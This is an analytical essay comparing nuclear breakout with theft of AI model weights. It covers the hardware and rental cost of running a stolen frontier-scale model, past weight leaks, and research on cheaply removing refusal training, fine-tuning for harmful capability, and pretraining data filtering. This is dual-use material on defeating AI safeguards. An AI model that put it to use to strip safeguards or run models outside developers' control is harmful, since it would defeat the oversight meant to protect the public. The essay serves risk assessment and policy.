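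These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they have different endpoints. The short ones are for enriched uranium or a crude device, and the longest is for a weapon Iran could deliver, most plausibly by missile. Inspectors in Iraq drew the same distinction. The estimates also vary in their political assumptions. US intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so an estimate of months means months after a decision to build one, if nobody interferes.

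The attackers tried to lengthen both periods. They destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Israel also bombed the headquarters of a military research organisation that Western governments associate with weapons work, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Strikes at Isfahan, in central Iran, hit facilities for turning uranium into metal. In July 2025 the Pentagon said the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years, while an early US intelligence assessment had suggested only a few months. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer because they don't know what survived.

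One particular worry is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the IAEA in 2025 but has never let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the IAEA as not knowing the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material". If the plant holds working centrifuges, further enrichment could still be quick. If it is empty, Iran would have to rebuild first or try to use the 60 percent uranium as it is, which is possible in principle but would require more material and a bulkier device. Iraq's planners had considered a similar compromise.

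### Time to find out and time to act

In each real case, the people with the material still had work to do or a buyer to find, and something stopped them or set them back before they had a weapon. The smuggling cases fit fairly well with the idea that this delay gave others time to discover the danger and respond, but nobody outside Iraq knew about the danger there.

Iraq timed its plan around IAEA inspections. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a plan to divert the fuel after the agency's routine visit in November 1990 and complete the final stage by April 1991. If there had been no war and Iraq had started in January, it could have processed all the new and lightly used fuel by about April. If inspectors had returned before the device was ready, they would have found fuel missing or been refused entry. Other governments would then have had months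 at best to agree on a response to a country that had just occupied its neighbour.

The coalition bombed the plants from the air without knowing what they were for. The IAEA learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, when Iraqi officials disclosed it during technical talks, according to the agency's letter in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The need to build a weapon still protected people, but only because a war over Kuwait happened to interrupt the project before it was finished. If Iraq had already built a device lacking only its core, the same diversion could have succeeded. Albright estimated that Iraq could complete a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough HEU if it had prepared all the other components.

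Inspectors had tracked Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for years and could give its size to a tenth of a kilogram. Israel and the United States attacked before Iran had built a weapon, and the IAEA then lost sight of the material. In November 2026, 17 months later, the agency still had no access to the bombed sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that September, but its fuel is enriched to only 4.5 percent. Iran says it cannot discuss further monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme and has joined Britain, France and Germany in demanding that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*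 (2026).

The strikes probably delayed a weapon, since rebuilding plants and replacing scientists is slow. They also made it harder to know how long the delay would last. A government that wants to intervene again has to find material that could fit in a few vehicles, or notice preparations at a workshop whose location it may not know. The work the holder still has to do gives other governments a chance to intervene only if they can detect it.

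## What does it take to run stolen model weights?

To run the stolen weights of a leading AI model, a thief needs a machine with enough fast memory to hold them, suitable software, some knowledge that the files may not contain, and someone who can put these together. A single server with eight current accelerators is enough for one of the largest open-weight models and rents for about $2,100 a day. It runs one copy of the model, which can handle a few long jobs at once, so a thief who wants thousands of AI workers needs a data centre.

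### What a thief needs besides the files

Memory is usually the largest expense. A cheap disk can store the weights but is far too slow to run the model from, because the accelerators have to reread much of the model for every token. Operators therefore load the whole model into the accelerators' own memory. The biggest models don't fit on any single accelerator, so software splits them across several.

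The accelerators then need fast links between them. In tensor parallelism, the common method, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer and computes part of the result, and they must all combine their parts before the calculation can continue. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a widely used free program for running large models, describes a simple version with two exchanges per layer. A 93-layer model generating 100 tokens a second would then need more than 18,000 exchanges a second. Accelerators inside one server have special links for this traffic. Ordinary network cables can carry it between servers, but slowly.

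The thief also has to interpret the files, which hold long lists of numbers in labelled blocks. This requires the model's architecture and its tokenizer, a table that matches each piece of text with the number the model uses for it. A large model's table can have 160,000 entries. With the wrong table, a working model would produce gibberish. Chat models also expect special markers that show where each message starts and ends, and work badly without them.

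Free inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang automate most of the remaining steps for the architectures they support. They load the weights, divide them among the accelerators and share the machine's time among users. If the architecture is unsupported, someone has to extend the program first.

Even with a supported model, an operator has to match drivers, network settings and software versions across the machines. This is specialist work, but thousands of companies employ people to do it. Unlike bomb design, it can be learned openly in an ordinary job. Removing the model's refusals is a separate task, which a thief can skip if they only want a capable model for ordinary work.

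### Kimi K3 as a stand-in

Developers of closed models keep the models' sizes secret, so the best available example is a large open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

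The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3's files and measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB), or about 1.56 terabytes (TB), according to its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 TB. Each group of 32 weights also shares a scaling number, which brings the total to about 1.5 TB. The remainder comes from parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, such as the attention layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists these parts from the model's configuration file.

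Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 TB. That is enough to hold the weights and leaves roughly 740 GB for everything else, mainly the stored context of conversations in progress. The vLLM project says the model "can barely fit" on such a server. Several other hardware combinations also work.

| Accelerators | Servers | Total memory | Who reports that it works |
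|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 1 | 2.3 TB | vLLM |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 1 | 2.3 TB | vLLM and AMD |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2 | 2.3 TB | vLLM |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 2 | about 3 TB | vLLM |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 4 | 2.7 TB | Hyperstack |

The H200 entry comes from vLLM's deployment recipe *Kimi K3* (2026), which lists the difficulty as "hard". AMD (2026) published its own tested configuration the day Moonshot released the weights.

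Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but this is advice about efficiency for a company with many customers, and a thief with no customers can ignore it. Hyperstack's technical account of the model explains that inference runs more efficiently when more accelerators share fast links. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, gives eight accelerators as the minimum and several servers for "real production traffic".

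Hyperstack's test shows that K3 can run on older equipment. On July 28, the day after the release, the company ran the model on 32 H100s, accelerators that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that were not on vLLM's list of supported hardware for K3. Only ordinary Ethernet connected the four servers. Hyperstack says a clean run costs about $55 and takes about 52 minutes from renting the machines to a working model, with most of that time spent downloading the files. The model answered questions, used two software tools and correctly described a test image.

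It was slow, at 5.8 tokens a second for a single user. That is roughly 260 words a minute, about as fast as a person reads, but K3 uses many of its tokens for reasoning before it answers (109 of 135 in the first exchange). The network was one cause of the slowness. Another was that H100s lack circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so the software had to expand the weights to 16 bits during each calculation.

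Hyperstack rents out accelerators, so it had an interest in making the job look easy. Its 52-minute figure also excludes the time its engineers spent working out the instructions, and they had help from a configuration that SGLang's developers had already published for four H100 servers. A thief working alone would probably need days of trial and error.

The same test shows that total memory is a rough guide to the hardware someone needs. About 19 H100s could hold the files, but Hyperstack needed 32. With tensor parallelism, the number of accelerators must divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads (parallel units within a layer) and its internal width of 7,168. Sixteen divides both, but each accelerator would then have to hold 91 gibibytes (GiB) of weights and has room for only 79. The next number that works is 32. Some of vLLM's layouts also divide the model by layers, which loosens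 this rule.

Moonshot AI's newer model, K3.1 Pro, needs the same hardware. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more of the training that follows a model's initial training. Moonshot published the weights in early November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same figures of 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active. K3.1 Pro is also a reasonable stand-in for what a thief might want. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had scored it above several leading closed models and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

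A closed model of similar ability could still be much bigger. One five times the size of K3, stored in the same way, would take up 7.8 TB and need four B300 servers. The stolen files might also be at 16 bits per weight, in which case even a model of K3's size would take up 5.6 TB. Engineers routinely compress such files, though a model may lose some quality if its developer did not train it for four-bit weights. Each of these changes multiplies the hardware needed by a small number, so running the model would still not require a national project.

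### What running it costs

The estimated market price for renting a B300 was $10.85 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, a server with eight of them cost $86.80 an hour, or $2,083 a day. Renting older chips would not save money. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put actual H100 deals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. Even at the lower price, 32 H100s cost $2,104 a day, slightly more than the B300 server, which does the same job many times faster.

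The table below divides those rents by measured speeds to give the cost per million tokens, which depends on how busy the machine is. vLLM measured its speeds on GB300s, which are closely related to B300s, so the figures for the B300 server are approximate.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300, one user | 111 | $217 |
| 8 B300, one user, with speculative decoding | 331 | $73 |
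| 32 H100, one user | 5.8 | $4,200 |
| 32 H100, four requests at once | 14 | $1,740 |

In speculative decoding, a small helper model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This makes generation faster, and the check keeps the quality the same.

Commercial prices are far lower. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reported that by July 30, three days after the release, the cheapest outside providers charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, according to Willison.

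Most of the gap comes from sharing hardware among users. To produce a token, the accelerators read billions of weights from memory, and they can use the same read for many users at once. A mixture-of-experts model needs especially many simultaneous users to share its hardware efficiently. With 16 of 896 experts active per token, a pass must include 56 tokens for each expert to process one token on average. A lone user pays for the whole machine and leaves most of it idle. At the other extreme, vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per GPU on large GB300 systems. At the B300's rental price, that would be about $1.50 per million tokens, although the count may include input tokens, which are cheaper to process.

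For a small group, the daily rent is therefore a better measure than a price per token. A thief who finds that too expensive could run the model for fewer hours. One B300 server with speculative decoding can produce more than nine million tokens, or about seven million English words, in eight hours for less than $700.

Buying the machines costs more than renting them but leaves no record with a cloud company. On the discussion pages of Moonshot AI's Hugging Face repository for K3, users guessed that new hardware would cost $1 million to $1.5 million and used accelerators at least $350,000. One user proposed 16 of Nvidia's small desktop machines for about $100,000, but had not yet got K3 running on them. These are enthusiasts' estimates, and some participants in the thread got basic arithmetic wrong, so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. A successful criminal gang could afford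 even the highest of them.

Training a model costs far more than running it. The $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 would rent the eight-accelerator server for about a century. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token and inference takes two, so training needs only about three times as much computation per token. Most of the cost difference arises because developers train on trillions of tokens, while a user may need only a few thousand.

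### One working copy or thousands

A small group may need to run only one copy of the model. Someone who wants it to do the work of a large staff must run many tasks at once, and each task takes memory and computing time.

Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded sessions of a coding agent, a model that carries out long programming jobs by itself. The median session had 65 turns, with medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per turn. After loading K3, one B300 server had room to store about 3.25 million tokens of context. Its total output rose until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, the server kept discarding context and recomputing it, and the share of stored work it reused fell below 10 percent, although 95 percent could have been reused.

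On this evidence, K3 needs roughly one accelerator for each long-running agent. Later software needs fewer. vLLM's guide includes layouts that run up to 56 sessions at once on 16 GB200 accelerators, or 3.5 per accelerator, partly by keeping context in the servers' ordinary memory. Each session then gets a smaller share of the machine and runs more slowly.

A thousand agents would therefore need between 290 and 1,000 accelerators, which would cost about $65,000 to $260,000 a day to rent. A million agents would need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Very few organisations own that many, and those that do already use them for something else.

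How much a thief gains from stolen weights therefore depends on how many copies it needs to run. A criminal group with a rented server gets nearly everything it could use, because a few copies can do most of the work that a few people can supervise. A state that wants a workforce of AI researchers or hackers saves the cost of training, but its chips still limit how many copies it can run, so restricting its access to chips would reduce what it gains from the theft. Even so, it could run its first copies as soon as anyone else could and assign them to its most important tasks.

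### How quickly people used leaked weights

Three leaks show how long it took outsiders to run models that their owners had not meant to publish.

| Model | Leak | Early public use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 6–7, 2022 | Support in a popular free program by about October 8 | 1 to 2 days |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 3, 2023 | On a laptop by March 10 | 1 week |
| Mistral's "Miqu" | January 28, 2024 | Users' test results within about 2 days | 2 days at most |

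NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, said that intruders had broken into its code repositories on October 6, 2022. Its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model released that August, and enthusiasts already had free software for running such models. To run NovelAI's version, the developer of the most popular program only had to add support for a few extra components.

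This case appears to conflict with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that they knew of no confirmed theft of weights. The company confirmed the break-in but described the loss as software and source code, and the model was far smaller than today's language models. It is still the clearest public example of intruders taking a model and strangers using it.

Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and on March 3 someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People with powerful graphics cards were running the model within days. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that compressed the smallest version, which had seven billion parameters, so that it could run on a MacBook. Others soon had it working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, though very slowly.

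An anonymous account posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face in January 2024. Three days later, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. The model had about 70 billion parameters, and the leaked files were already in llama.cpp's format, so anyone with that program and a well-equipped home computer could run them straight away.

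All three cases were easy because the models were small and used publicly known architectures. Meta had published the code for running LLaMA before the weights leaked. The gaps in the table mostly measure how long volunteers, who weren't being paid to hurry, took to put existing pieces together.

Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Miqu, which makes it harder to host and operate, but outside firms still ran it almost at once. vLLM supported it on release day and thanked Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal as its inference partners. Within three days, several providers were selling access. However, its developer, Moonshot, wanted them to succeed, so it had shared the architecture in advance and worked with the engineers who adapted the software. Chen and colleagues found K3 easier to set up on the first day than DeepSeek V4, an earlier Chinese model, and attributed this to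 better documentation and preparation.

The leaks show that outsiders can use weights without the owner's help, and K3 shows that they can run a very large model within days. No public case combines the two. Someone who stole a leading closed model with an unpublished architecture would start the technical work from a worse position than anyone in these examples.

### What a thief may be missing

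An undocumented architecture is the most serious of these problems. K3 shows how unusual a modern design can be. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". Most of K3's layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token, and each layer can draw selectively on the results of much earlier ones. The vLLM team had to redesign part of how its program stores context.

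Somebody who had only K3's weights could use the sizes of the blocks to work out facts such as the number of layers, the number of experts and the internal width. But the block sizes don't reveal the formulas for a new type of layer. They also don't reveal that the router picks 16 experts per token, or that a function inside K3's layers uses the constants 4.0 and 25.0, both of which the published configuration file specifies.

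However, a thief can test guesses about the settings on any text, because a model with the wrong settings usually predicts the next word worse than one with the right settings. This works well when a few numbers are unknown, but badly when several unfamiliar operations are wrong at once, since correcting one of them may bring no visible improvement.

Some mistakes are also hard to notice. vLLM's guide warns that a mismatch between two settings for AMD accelerators can "corrupt output without an error". Hyperstack relays Moonshot's warning that K3's answers may become highly unstable if the software fails to return the model's earlier reasoning to it. A thief might blame the stolen model for poor answers caused by the set-up.

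How much this matters depends on what else the thief took. The code that runs the model is tiny compared with the weights, and an intruder who can copy terabytes of weights from a company's systems has a good chance of finding it. An insider may already know the architecture. Without the code or knowledge of the architecture, experienced engineers might need weeks or months to get the model running, but this is a guess, because no public case has tested it. They would also need to do this work only once. K3.1 Pro kept K3's architecture, so anyone who had worked out how to run K3 could have run K3.1 Pro immediately, and could have sold the instructions along with the weights.

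Custom chips are a weaker obstacle. Some developers run their models on chips that outsiders cannot buy, such as Google's own designs, and their inference code may not work on other chips. But weights are only numbers, and other chips can do the same arithmetic. K3 runs on several generations of Nvidia accelerators and on AMD's. TechNode reports that Huawei supports K3.1 Pro on its Ascend 950 and Atlas A3 systems, and vLLM's guide links to a version of K3 in a different number format for Huawei's chips. Models usually run more slowly on hardware the developer didn't have in mind, as happened on Hyperstack's H100s. A thief without the original code has to write new code, but this is mostly the same work as reconstructing the architecture.

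The thief would also lack the developer's speed-ups. For K3, the company Inferact trained a helper model that roughly triples the speed for a single user, and gave it away. Nobody would do this for stolen weights, but the thief could train a similar helper on the stolen model's own output or accept slower speeds.

The search tools and other software around a model, often called scaffolding, also affect what it can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and 56 percent with general-purpose tools, according to Moonshot's model card.

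But good substitutes are easy to get, and the same model card suggests that K3 performs about as well with them. On a software engineering test called DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own coding tool and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a free alternative. On Moonshot's internal coding test, it scored 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9 with Moonshot's tool. These are the developer's own results from only two coding tests. A model trained with only one set of private tools might lose more performance without them.

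Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights, answers objections like these by arguing that the remaining obstacles are small compared with the effort of producing the weights. This is clearly true of the financial cost. A few engineers working for several months and a few rented servers might cost one or two million dollars, while training costs tens or hundreds of millions.

His reply has the same weakness as the Defense Department's 90 percent figure for nuclear weapons: the remaining work can still be too much for a small group. We have better evidence about the remaining work for weights, because volunteers and ordinary companies have repeatedly done most of it in public. The untested part is reconstructing an unknown architecture. That could well stop a thief with no experienced engineers, but it would probably only delay a state.

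Mistakes are also much easier to recover from with weights than with a single batch of stolen uranium. If the settings are wrong, the operator can change them and start again with the same files. Once the files were in place, starting the model on Hyperstack's cluster took 11 minutes and cost about $12.

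## Which safeguards survive the theft, and what does removing them cost?

Most safeguards around a commercial AI model do not survive the theft of its weights, because they run on the developer's machines and a thief can run the model without them. A trained tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so it survives, but researchers have removed it from many models for little money and with little loss of ability. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, and the resulting lack of knowledge is the hardest safeguard to undo.

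### Where each safeguard sits

A request to a hosted model passes through several checks. The provider may ask who the customer is. One filter, often a smaller AI model, screens the request, and another screens the answer before the customer sees it. The provider also logs the exchange, looks for patterns of misuse and closes accounts. None of these safeguards is in the weight files. A thief who copied the filters too would have no reason to switch them on, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who holds the model.

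| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a thief must do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer's service | Nothing |
| Customer checks and account bans | Developer's service | Nothing |
| Logging and monitoring | Developer's service | Nothing |
| Updates and withdrawal | Developer's service | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Train them away, if they get in the way |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | Supply the knowledge |

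The developer also cannot correct its mistakes in a stolen copy. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not roll back the copies people already had of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which was soon being downloaded more than three million times a month.

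A stolen closed model could be less protected than a published one. A company that plans to publish weights knows that its filters will not go with them and can prepare for that, while a company that plans to keep its weights has less reason to, since its filters stop many requests that the model itself would answer. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that stolen closed weights would pose the risks of open ones "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Some developers also keep versions that refuse almost nothing, for their own tests, and a thief who copied one would have few if any refusals to remove. OpenAI, for example, has used a "helpful-only" version of its o3 model in research.

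### What it costs to remove refusals

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer later trains it to refuse certain requests, using far less data. This changes what the model will say but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone who wants that knowledge only has to change the behaviour again.

In the best-known example, from 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. In another early experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the refusals from its hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses that result to argue that restricting weights is misdirected because hosted models are vulnerable too, but a company that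 runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data or close the account, and it can do neither for a copy on somebody else's machine.

The most thorough recent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), subjected each of 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model then answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model failed, including five versions that other researchers had specially hardened, and even the most resistant reached more than 0.74.

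The 90 percent condition matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the team dropped the condition and aimed only for the most harmful-looking answers, one model's general score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent. A thief who did this would have a compliant but much less capable model. But they would still have the original files and could try again, much as the researchers tried dozens of settings for each attack.

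Bigger models do not seem to resist safeguard removal better. In early experiments by the same team, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, both higher than smaller related models under the same attack. The evidence is thinner for models above that size. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but that removal gets harder with size and can make the model perform worse.

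Nobody appears to have published the cost of removing safeguards from a model as large as Kimi K3. If the job took a week on ten of the eight-accelerator servers that can run K3, it would cost about $146,000 at late-2026 rental prices, plus the time of someone who has trained very large models before. That is more than a hobbyist would pay, but a small fraction of the cost of training such a model.

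Researchers have tried, so far without much success, to make models keep refusing harmful requests after an attacker retrains them. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams test these defences, the best last for only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The results may differ partly because the developers end their own tests too soon. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defended versions of each of four models against longer attacks and argues that a defence which holds early on weakens as the attacker keeps training.

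Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences and found none that withstood a full-strength attack. One of the few that helped at all also made the model much less capable. A published model hardened with it scored about 18 percent on the general test before anyone had attacked it, against 45 percent for the ordinary version. Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, and one cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might stop a casual user who gives up after one attempt, but someone who has stolen terabytes of weights is unlikely to give up so soon.

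Removing a model's safety training has the intended effect. Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Third parties had already removed the safety training from two of them, and those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, though their help was not necessarily correct or useful. Models that nobody had tampered with also often failed to refuse outright, since outright refusals made up only 57 percent of the answers across all 27 models.

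Some models have no safeguards to remove for some purposes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it helped with developing software exploits and with offensive cyber operations "without pushback".

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives a thief access to what a model already knows. With more money, the thief could also train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI studied both possibilities before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether that would go beyond what people could already get elsewhere.

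The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch, much like a well-funded thief. That budget was mostly meant for improving the model's skills, so it doesn't estimate the cost of removing refusals. The team then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools, which are better than most thieves would have.

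The retrained model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

For biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's leading model of early 2025, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In separate tests, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found it and o3 about equal on average.

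Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. After training on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, the model improved on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

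OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and this helped OpenAI decide to publish.

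The study is unusually candid for a developer, and it partly answers Hadley's complaint that no major open-weight release has come with a published test of this kind. An attacker might have done better than the researchers, who admit that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had left out of the training data.

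The reassurance applies to gpt-oss, not to stolen weights in general. OpenAI justified the release by the model's modest abilities, since its refusals had failed completely. In the summer of 2025, the company was already treating a stronger hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and relying on safeguards around it that a thief would not take with the weights. The cybersecurity result became outdated even faster. In April 2026, Mozilla said it had used an Anthropic model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

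### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge, the obvious remedy is to keep it from learning that knowledge by filtering the pretraining data. An attacker who removes the refusals then still has to teach the model the missing subject.

Removing only part of a model's biology training data may do very little to limit its knowledge of biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology questions as its general ability would predict.

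O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without texts related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

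The team tested the models with questions on relatively harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They cleaned up the test first, because a model could get 46 percent of the multiple-choice answers right by always picking the longest one. On the cleaned-up questions, the filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered one, and on the hardest format they did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no decline. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

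This is still a low financial barrier. Each of the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 accelerators, which comes to $170 at $5 an hour per accelerator. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more for very little. They hope that getting the data will be harder. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a package of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. A thief who wanted to teach a model genuinely dangerous biology would have to find or write the material, and would need expertise to tell good material from bad.

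Overcoming this safeguard takes specialist knowledge as well as money, so of the obstacles in the weights themselves, it is the closest to the work a thief of fissile material must do. But it protects only one subject at a time, so a thief can use everything else the model can do straight away.

A thief may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with access to a textbook or web search can therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge at the time of use. One of the defences added after training helped against this, but none withstood retraining combined with supplied material. The team also points out that if a search engine can find the information, a person could have found it without the model, so the model may add little. But according to Casper and colleagues, nobody has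 tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field searches it as badly as a human novice would.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but it does not reliably prevent toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost anywhere. Hacking knowledge is particularly hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and both draw on ordinary programming. A developer that removed all of this material would have a worse product.

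Later work has improved the technique, mostly on small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because discarding whole documents also loses good text. To deal with documents that a filter has mislabelled, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers a dangerous subject into a separate set of weights during training, and finds that this removes the knowledge more thoroughly.

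*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes the largest reported gain, which came from actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. To bring a one-billion-parameter model treated this way up to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The extra computing would still cost little for a model this small. Finding the extra text is the main obstacle, and it may be harder for truly dangerous subjects, where good instructions may be scarcer than medical papers.

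Data filtering appears easier to undo in specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but the study puts the cost of a single retraining run at about $50.

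These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models are better at inferring facts from scattered hints, so keeping a subject out of them may require stricter filtering. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, but the public accounts that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no precise details of what the companies had removed or how well it had worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much knowledge a thief would have to add to a stolen leading model. For many subjects, the thief may not need to add any.

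Filtering could offer more protection when a developer keeps its model closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted customers. Someone who stole only the weights would then get a model without that knowledge.

### Access and possession

Two events in 2026 show the difference between using a model on someone else's machines and holding a copy. In April, a few members of a private online chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it is good at finding security flaws. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used details that hackers had taken from another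 company to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

Nothing in that account suggests that the group ever had the weights, although the headline used the word "leaked". The group used the model on machines controlled by Anthropic or its suppliers, so Anthropic could trace the route and close it, but only if it noticed the access. The group had reportedly been using the model since the day it was announced and still had access when the story appeared. By the same account, it had not carried out any cyberattacks, but Anthropic had no part in that choice.

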